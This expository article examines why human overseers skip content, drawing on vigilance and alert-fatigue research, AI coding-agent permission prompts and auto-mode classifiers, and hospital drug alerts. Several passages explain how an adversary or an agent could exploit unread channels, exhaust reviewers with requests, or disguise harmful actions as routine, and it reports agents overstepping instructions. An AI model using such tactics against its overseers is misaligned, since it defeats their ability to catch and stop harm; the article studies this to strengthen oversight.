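# Low-Attention Channels as Blind Spots in Human Oversight of AI

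## What a low-attention channel is and why people stop reading

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people check what AI systems do and stop them when they do something harmful. Most of this checking is reading. A programmer reads the commands that an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions such as editing files or sending messages) asks to run, a reviewer reads the code the agent wrote, and an office worker reads the email it drafted. But nobody reads everything, and people tend to skip the same kinds of text, such as the fortieth permission prompt of the day, the legal text at the foot of an email, or a generated file that no one expects to hold anything new.

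A *low-attention channel* is a route into a system or decision whose content the responsible people habitually skip or skim. The *overseer* is the person responsible for noticing and stopping harmful content or actions. An *adversary* is anyone, human or AI, who chooses where to place harmful content so that the overseer misses it. The habit matters because an adversary can learn it from outside and plan around it. A reader who skipped pages at random would also miss a lot, but an adversary could not predict which pages.

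The problem is much older than AI. Hospital doctors dismiss drug warnings, investors buy bonds without reading the contracts behind them, and airport screeners search bags for weapons that are almost never there. AI agents give people much more to check, and the system being supervised may itself contain an adversary.

### Skipped content and hidden content

A low-attention channel contains material that an overseer can read and whose problems they could see if they read it carefully. A skipped contract clause qualifies, because more time and more willingness to read would help. White text on a white background does not, because the reader needs a tool to make it visible, and neither does a program in machine code that the reviewer cannot follow. The boundary depends on the reader. An ordinary recipient cannot see white text in an email, but an administrator with the raw message open can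 see it and may not bother to read it.

Even an expert who is searching hard can look at something without noticing it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be early cancers. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. It faded in and out as the radiologist scrolled through the slices. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, though eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at the spot where it was.

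The radiologists found far more nodules than a comparison group of untrained people, none of whom saw the gorilla either. The experiment shows that skill at finding one kind of target offers little protection against missing another kind. It doesn't estimate how often doctors miss disease, because a gorilla is not a medical finding. Similarly, a reviewer who checks AI-written code for bugs may miss a deliberately planted weakness that does not look like a bug. The probability that a reviewer opens a channel is therefore separate from the probability that they notice a problem in it.

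### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers patrolling the Bay of Biscay became more likely to miss the blips that indicated German submarines as their watches went on. *Vigilance*, a review for Sandia National Laboratories (See, 2014), notes that the observers were highly motivated, which made the failures more troubling. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

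Mackworth built a stand-in for the radar screen. People watched a blank clock face on which a pointer moved 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally it made a double jump of 0.6 inches, and they had to press a key when they saw one. The main session lasted two hours. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, no more than 1% of the pointer's movements required a response.

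Detection fell most between the first half-hour and the second, then declined more slowly. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on tank crews and similar teams, puts the early loss at about 10%. Later studies found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it comes in the first 15. Psychologists use the term *vigilance decrement* for this decline in detecting rare signals as a monitoring task goes on.

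Mackworth also tried some remedies. Shalev reports that a 30-minute break after the first half-hour fully restored detection. Other participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made their detection worse overall, but it rose sharply when they received the message, after an hour, to try harder. Mackworth told a further group to be on high alert and expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a supposed danger zone, but this briefing had no effect.

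Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the first 75 years of this research, count the telephone call as a salient interruption. They say that feedback on performance also helps, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. If they are right, the call helped because it interrupted people, not because it urged them to pay attention, and reminding reviewers to stay alert is unlikely to help an organisation.

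A large volume of harmless material can itself make people worse at detecting harmful items. According to the National Academies, people detect signals more slowly and less often when background events come faster, even when the chance that any one event is a signal stays constant. Adding more places to watch has a less consistent effect. Jerison had people monitor three displays at once and found that performance declined from the first signal onward. Adams and associates used 6 to 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, though their participants missed signals throughout.

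Only part of this applies to someone supervising an AI agent. Mackworth's participants could not control the pace of the clock they watched, whereas a reviewer of AI-written code sets the pace and can take breaks. The vigilance decrement fits best where the work resembles Mackworth's task, such as following a live feed of an agent's actions or clearing a long queue of near-identical items. It cannot explain why a well-rested person who has just started work skips an email footer.

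### What declines: sensitivity, criterion or looking

Signal detection theory, a branch of the study of perception, distinguishes two reasons an overseer may start to miss more harmful items. The overseer's *sensitivity*, which is how well they can tell harmful items from harmless ones, may have fallen. Or their *criterion*, which is how much evidence they want before calling an item harmful, may have risen.

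Suppose a reviewer gives every item a mental score for suspiciousness. Harmless items score 0 on average and harmful items score 2, and both kinds scatter around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, here 2. The reviewer flags everything that scores above a cut-off, which is the criterion. Now let 1,000 items arrive, 10 of them harmful. With the cut-off at 1, the reviewer catches 84% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. The catch rate can drop to about 50% in several ways:

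| What changes | Harmful items caught, of 10 | Harmless items flagged, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (d′ is 2, cut-off is 1) | 8.4 | 157 |
| The cut-off rises to 2 | 5.0 | 23 |
| Sensitivity falls to 1 | 5.0 | 157 |
| The reviewer looks at only 60% of items | 5.0 | 94 |

An analyst needs the false alarms as well as the misses to tell the last three rows apart, and could still misread the bottom row. The standard formulas give it a sensitivity of about 1.3 and a stricter criterion, even though the reviewer's judgement has not changed and the reviewer just wasn't looking. Klein and Feltmate make the general point that this kind of analysis cannot easily distinguish a period of inattention from a more cautious criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity.

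Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether the vigilance decrement comes from a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity. That year Broadbent and Gregory reported a stricter criterion, while Mackworth and Taylor reported a loss of sensitivity. Parasuraman sorted later experiments and concluded that sensitivity falls only when items arrive quickly and the observer must compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found sensitivity losses in the great majority, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted none.

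Thomson and colleagues later argued that many such losses are artefacts. People raise almost no false alarms in an easy task, so when they grow more cautious, only their hits can drop, and their calculated sensitivity falls. To test this, the researchers had people pick out words for four-legged animals from a stream of other words. One group also saw decoys, the names of animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When the researchers compared only the targets and the decoys, people had grown more cautious over time but were no less able to tell the two apart.

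Recent work tends to support this view. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani found evidence for a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, which are moments when a person fails to respond regardless of what is on the screen. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies using the same method found only the changes in criterion and lapses to be robust. McCarley has since co-written a 2026 paper whose title lists changes in bias, lapses and guessing "but not sensitivity" (cited in Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek's 2026 survey, *Advances in vigilance research*). Klein and Feltmate still think sensitivity loss shouldn't be ruled out in every setting, and they want the older comparisons of task types redone with methods that avoid the artefact.

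Researchers also disagree about why people lapse or grow cautious. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) describe the main competing explanations. One is that monitoring uses up a limited mental resource. Another is that monotony leaves people under-aroused, so they respond automatically. A newer explanation is that attention given to one task is unavailable for others, so people gradually shift it to whatever seems more worthwhile.

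In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people combine a driving task with a target-detection task for about 12 minutes and saw signs of all three. Lupiáñez and colleagues point to new experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance, which simple depletion does not easily explain. The cause matters for oversight because changing incentives and working rhythm can help reviewers who have stopped looking or who hesitate to flag things, but would do much less for reviewers who can no longer tell which items need flagging.

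### Habituation, automation bias and the decision not to read

*Habituation* is a weakening response to a stimulus that keeps repeating without consequence, and it can occur without a long period of monitoring. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, showed computer security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. People habituated less to warnings that changed their appearance, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements. Permission prompts from AI coding agents may well cause habituation too, because they look much alike and what follows them is nearly always harmless.

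*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without independent checking. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a simulated flight task in which some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its advice when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were fully reliable. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. An automated check can therefore create a low-attention channel, because people stop looking at what the machine has already passed.

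In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial process control, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave that same operator to monitor the machine. Drawing on vigilance research, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm could monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge also doubted the usual fix of making operators keep a log, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

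A good record of responses, whether of button presses or approvals, is weak evidence that anyone was paying attention. In a 1952 sleep-deprivation experiment with Mackworth's clock, the psychologist Brian Shackel's scores never got worse, even after days without sleep. According to Gizmodo, Shackel explained years later that he had paced the room counting clicks and pressed the button when the pointer had travelled further than his count. This usually worked because the experimenters allowed 15 seconds for a response.

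Some skipping is sensible. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that computer users who ignore security advice are often making a sound economic choice. He calculated that if users spent even a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid fraudulent sites, their time would cost about a hundred times as much as all the losses from such fraud.

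The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent's prompts. If a prompt takes 20 seconds to read and the reader's time costs $60 an hour, each reading costs 33 cents. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and the reader catches 80% of the harmful ones, reading is worth the cost only when a missed one would do more than about $4,200 of damage. Renaming a file in a scratch folder would do far less damage than that, so it makes sense to click through that prompt.

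People seem to make this sort of adjustment without calculating. The National Academies note that observers shift their attention toward the parts of a display where signals appear more often. Observers also seem to adjust their expectations about frequency over time. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies to support the idea that observers first overestimate how common targets are, then report fewer and fewer until their reports match the true rate. Part of the vigilance decrement may therefore come from observers learning the true rate.

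The weak point in this reasoning is the figure of one in 10,000. The reader estimates it from experience, which is a good guide when harm arises by accident. But an adversary can raise the rate in whichever channel the reader has stopped reading.

### What an adversary gains from the pattern

An overseer might have four channels and read 90% of the items in the first, 50% in the second, 10% in the third and 1% in the fourth. The overseer has an 80% chance of catching each harmful item they read.

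| Share of the channel the overseer reads | Harmful items caught | Harm done if something else acts on the content | Harm done if only the reader can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 28% | 18% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| 10% | 8% | 92% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.2% |

The overseer catches about 30% of harmful items, the average of the second column, if they are spread evenly across the channels, but 0.8% if an adversary picks the channel. The people, their skill and their hours are the same in both cases.

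The adversary needs to know only which channel is read least, not the exact percentages. Partial knowledge also helps. An adversary who finds the least-read channel half the time, and otherwise chooses at random, faces a catch rate of 15.5%. With random placement, the overseer is more likely than not to catch at least one of two attempts. In the least-read channel, it takes 87 attempts to reach those odds. More careful reading would barely help, since a reader who never missed anything would still catch only 1% of attempts there. The 80% detection rate is probably too high for a channel that people skim, because observers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

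The overseer's own records can make things worse. If 1,000 harmful items are spread evenly across four channels, 250 to each, the expected catches are 180, 100, 20 and 2. The last channel holds as much harm as the first, but a manager looking at those numbers could easily conclude that it is almost clean and that reading it wastes time. Dividing a fixed amount of reading against an opponent who adapts is a separate problem, but past catches alone are a poor basis for doing it.

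However, skipped content does harm only if something other than the overseer acts on it. The last column of the table covers content that works solely through the person reading it, such as a letter meant to persuade the recipient to send money. The letter succeeds only when the recipient reads it and doesn't recognize the fraud, which happens 18% of the time in the best-read channel and 0.2% of the time in the least-read one. A fraudster who relies on persuasion will therefore avoid little-read channels such as the footer.

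An adversary prefers a channel that people don't read when a court, a computer or an AI model will act on its contents anyway. A court can enforce a contract clause that no investor read. A computer runs a line in a generated file whether or not a reviewer opened it. AI models can also act on ordinary prose. When only people handled a mailbox, an instruction in the small print of an email could do little, because people who skipped it didn't act on it. An AI assistant that reads whole messages and can send replies may follow that instruction before its user has read past the subject line.

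## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

An AI coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands on a programmer's computer. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a broken login page, and the agent works and checks the results until it considers the task finished. One bad command can wipe a database or publish a password, so agents commonly ask for the user's approval before they act.

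*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and the agent they used most often was Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode pauses before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. The user sees the request and can approve it, refuse it, or tell Claude Code not to ask again about such commands.

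A programmer can approve a prompt in a second, but may need much longer to understand it. One of the 18 programmers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Reading the finished code is no substitute for checking each prompt because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a secret, without leaving any trace in the code.

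Users who tire of the prompts can avoid most of them. Some write allow rules, which approve a family of commands in advance. Others run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, or use a bypass mode that skips the prompts. Users who keep the prompts approve most of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported a 93% approval rate and attributed it to *approval fatigue*, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. By August the rate was 97%.

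### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a direct test of whether people notice a dangerous permission prompt. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

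Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's classifier, an automated check that allows or blocks actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, so the rest of the table can be worked out by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
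| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the classifier and human review would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have caught about 17 if they had done as well on those commands as on the rest. The numbers are small, but they suggest that commands that look harmless to the classifier tend to look harmless to people too.

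The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, since testers failed to refuse about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. They may have arrived with the habit of clicking through such prompts, or they may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

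In its account, Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear whether the misses came from low sensitivity, a strict criterion or not reading the prompt. Not reading seems likely when a professional tester approves a clearly dangerous command, but the published counts don't establish it.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands. That makes the rate much weaker evidence of reflexive approval. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users reject 3% of the harmless ones because they want something done differently. A user who catches every dangerous command will approve 96.9% of prompts, and a user who catches none will approve 97.0%, so the approval rate is almost useless for telling them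 apart. The share of drug alerts that hospital doctors override has a similar problem.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of permission requests, which shows that they do read some of what the agent presents. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene in an agent's work, 65% chose misunderstanding the task or heading in the wrong direction, while 34% chose a risky or destructive command. Most plan rejections are probably also about misunderstanding or direction rather than danger.

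The settings that users choose are better evidence of how little they read. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which shows no prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once. As of June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice allows nearly anything. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that users still see with these settings in place.

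The decline over a session is stronger evidence still, because every tester faced a command they should have refused. People may stop reading because ordinary commands are safe, but approving the dangerous one was still a mistake. However, testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that reached 50 prompts may have had a higher share of careless people from the start. Randomly assigning the dangerous prompt's position and following every tester to that point would remove this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the study did this.

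The testers had little reason to be careful, since losing a file in a study environment would not harm them. Of the 107 programmers who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions on permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The first effect looks larger to me, so 13.6% is probably too low for a programmer working on a live system.

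Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study in the announcement that it was making the classifier the default, and it chose the commands and the comparison. The raw counts are useful, but an independent team would have to repeat the experiment before anyone could assume that the 13.6% figure applies to human reviewers in general.

The most similar independent experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), produced a very different number. Yan recruited 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending messages, spending money and deleting things. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved every action individually stopped about 60% of these seven. Automated review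 by a model stopped about 54%, but the difference is small compared with the study's margins of error.

The two experiments differ in ways that favour Yan's participants. Overreach made up 39% of their prompts, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants had also just practised judging examples, and they saw only 18 prompts. People can evidently refuse a good share of bad requests when such requests are common and the session is brief. A third group in Yan's experiment could write rules to decide requests in advance, but chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. It let through about 60% of the overreach, nearly always by approving it when asked.

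### The change to automated approval

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Large organisations kept the choice of default for the time being. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which actions that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project folder, go ahead without review. The classifier, a language model, checks all other actions in two stages. A fast first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations,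 so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

In the March tests, the first pass alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Adding the second pass cut this to 0.4%, but the system then missed more dangerous actions. Of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the full system missed 17%. In most of the misses, it correctly classified the action as risky but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

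An adversary would look for these errors. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier and had Apollo test it again, partly on attacks Apollo had kept back. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Alongside the tester study, Anthropic published prompt-injection tests, in which outsiders hid instructions in material the agent read.

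The company examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode.

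These are shares of flagged sessions, though, so the comparison depends on how often each kind gets flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode ones, the overall rates of serious harm would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode in this period, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

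In its March post, the company called auto mode arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually reads every prompt, and in August it still advised users to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto mode also hands control back to the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. This recreates the problem Bainbridge described, because the person who has to take over has not been following the work. But a rare prompt may get more attention than the fiftieth in a series.

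### Why more review can let more danger through

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of a reviewer who tires. An automated guard gives each proposed action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The chance that this person catches a dangerous action depends on how many reviews they have already done:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

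Here ℓ is the number of reviews and C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to 80% at the 35th. It reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled agent actions, chosen to be difficult. Of these, 83 counted as dangerous, meaning they needed at least a person's approval. When the guard sent every action to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. At the best setting, the guard sent only 64% of all actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous actions got through, even though the guard was now allowing some of them without review.

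The improvement comes from shortening the reviewer's queue. The reviewer has a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action in 65th place. If the guard allows 20 harmless actions ahead of it, the dangerous action moves up to 45th place and the chance rises to 60%. But the guard will sometimes allow a dangerous action by mistake, so sending fewer actions to the reviewer helps only until those mistakes outweigh the reviewer's extra catches. That point changes with a fresher reviewer. With a capacity of 50, the best setting sent 72% of the actions to the reviewer and let 22% through.

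These results come from a simulation in which Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and Turan says the result follows from that assumption. The set of actions is also far more dangerous than ordinary traffic. If the guard could reliably recognise routine commands, holding them back in normal work would do even less harm than it does here. The guard could not do so on these difficult actions, and it caught every dangerous one only when it also sent the reviewer nearly every safe one.

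The model assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action, but Anthropic's fresh testers caught 17%. If real reviewers' catch rate falls from 17% to 5% as their workload grows, keeping them fresh raises the chance of catching each dangerous action by at most 12 percentage points, and most dangerous actions get through under any setting. Turan's result is then a reason not to add prompts, but removing some is unlikely to make the remaining ones a strong safeguard. The effect of workload also means that anyone able to generate enough requests can deliberately exhaust a reviewer.

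### Failing oversight or sensible delegation

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the decline in people's checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies build agents actively damages oversight, a problem they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goal while judging each step, following a long plan and foreseeing what might go wrong, and the material arrives faster than they can read it. They also get less practice at the work itself.

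Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' approvals. A tired user approves whatever is confident and easy to skim, so training on those approvals could produce agents whose work is easier to approve and harder to examine. An agent might also learn which problems its overseer is unlikely to inspect. The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not measure it in a deployed coding agent, and much of their evidence on declining skill comes from other kinds of automation or from self-reports.

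Their remedies include letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before asking for review, planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and enforcing breaks. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt to it.

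Other evidence suggests that people skip checks deliberately and somewhat sensibly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or had seen the system succeed repeatedly. Some knew exactly what they were skipping, while others realised only later, for instance when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

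In Salerno and colleagues' survey of programmers, 77% said they check permission prompts more carefully when the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 70% said they oversee the agent more closely when the work is important or risky. A third said they had become less careful about prompts over time. The researchers therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only mean that the person is tired or in a hurry.

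Users can also change how they check an agent's work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often. Someone who lets the agent run and steps in when it goes wrong may be overseeing it better than someone who clicks "approve" fifty times. This only works if the problem is visible in time, and a single command can leak a password before anyone can interrupt.

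The survey by Wu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with developers sensibly adjusting how closely they review. It found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven action types. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

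The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and those who knew about incidents may have been more candid about their habits. Still, the two surveys' findings are consistent if people adjust to how risky a request *looks*. Nearly all of Salerno and colleagues' respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, which sounds safe because it changes nothing. But an agent can expose passwords just by reading the file that contains them. Anyone trying to get a harmful action approved would therefore benefit from making it resemble the requests that people readily approve.

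### Where checks on an agent's work fail

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment that recorded people's behavior. Thirty-six people who knew basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained an error that made the supplied checks fail in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

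This was a test of reviewing code, not of approving commands, but it shows what can go wrong after a person decides to look. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. The researchers used logs and video to trace each attempt, and the other 43 failed at different points:

| What happened when the defect survived | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
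| Further checks were too general to target any requirement | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

In one task the code had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not reveal it. Most participants were active enough to have run a test like the refund one, but in 28 of the 43 failures they put their effort into something that couldn't have found the problem.

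Participants rarely noticed anything wrong. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though those groups had only seven and six people.

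A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing checks, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the apparent fading as suggestive.

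## Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Hospital staff were dismissing computer warnings long before programmers supervised AI agents. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software checks the order against a set of rules and the patient's record. It shows a warning if the dose looks too high or if the drug may interact badly with another drug or trigger a recorded allergy. The doctor can then change the order or *override* the warning and proceed. The *override rate* is the share of warnings that users override. *Alert fatigue* is the decline in attention that occurs when most warnings need no action.

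### A 39-fold overdose

In 2013 a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease went into hospital at the University of California, San Francisco, for a colonoscopy. That evening he was due one pill of the antibiotic Septra, but the staff gave him 38½. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at the university, later reconstructed the events in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

The error began with a safety check that worked. According to Salber's *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, a pharmacist asked the doctor to correct her original order to 160 mg. She typed 160, but the software was still using the unit from the earlier entry, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The correct dose was one 160 mg pill, and the mistake multiplied it by the patient's weight, which must have been about 38.5 kg.

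An overdose warning appeared and the doctor clicked out of it. According to EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, she had dozens of unfinished tasks and assumed the warning was another with no clinical significance. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer for a US health agency, adds that colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts". The signed order went back to the pharmacy. According to Wachter, in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, a pharmacist also saw a warning and clicked out of it.

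A robot then dispensed 38½ pills, a number that a person counting them out might have questioned. The nurse was covering an unfamiliar ward and had only given this antibiotic as a liquid or through a drip. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her and that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the screen confirmed the number. But the scan checked the pills against the order, so it couldn't reveal a mistake in the order itself. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the pills.

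The staff discovered the error only when he complained of anxiety, confusion and tingling, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He later had a seizure and stopped breathing, but recovered.

Two people dismissed a correct warning, and the later steps added little protection. The robot could only carry out the order, the scanner could only confirm it, and the nurse trusted the scanner over her own doubts. Wachter told The World that people defer to technology because "we've gotten so used to it being righter than we are".

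The software flagged the overdose twice, in the place where staff were supposed to look, and nobody chose to hide it. The case shows how warnings can go unread, but it isn't evidence of how an adversary would use a warning channel.

### How many warnings the staff saw

Wachter says that in one month the university's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts and its pharmacists received 160,000. The pharmacists' alerts averaged one every 16 seconds across the whole hospital, day and night, so anyone who investigated each one would have little time for other work.

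Bedside monitors also produce many alerts. PSNet cites a study in which the monitors on 66 adult intensive-care beds produced more than 2 million in a month. It converts this to 187 warnings per patient per day, but 2 million would be about 1,000 per bed per day, so the smaller figure probably covers only the audible ones. An intensive-care nurse told an interviewer that she would know to be scared about a patient if she heard silence.

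Wachter concludes that a needless alert does harm even when the doctor is right to dismiss it, because it makes the doctor less likely to read the next one. This matches what psychologists know about habituation. Anyone who adds a warning for one drug therefore makes doctors less likely to read other warnings, usually without knowing which ones.

### Override rates and correct overrides

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. For drug-interaction alerts, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (Ye and Bronstein, 2025) repeats an older range of 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%.

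Several newer figures are at or above the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. At a Canadian hospital, staff overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023 (Schneider, Punjani and colleagues, 2026, *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*). At an Alabama hospital in the same year, prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*). The hospitals' software and rules differ too much to conclude that overriding has increased, but it clearly persists.

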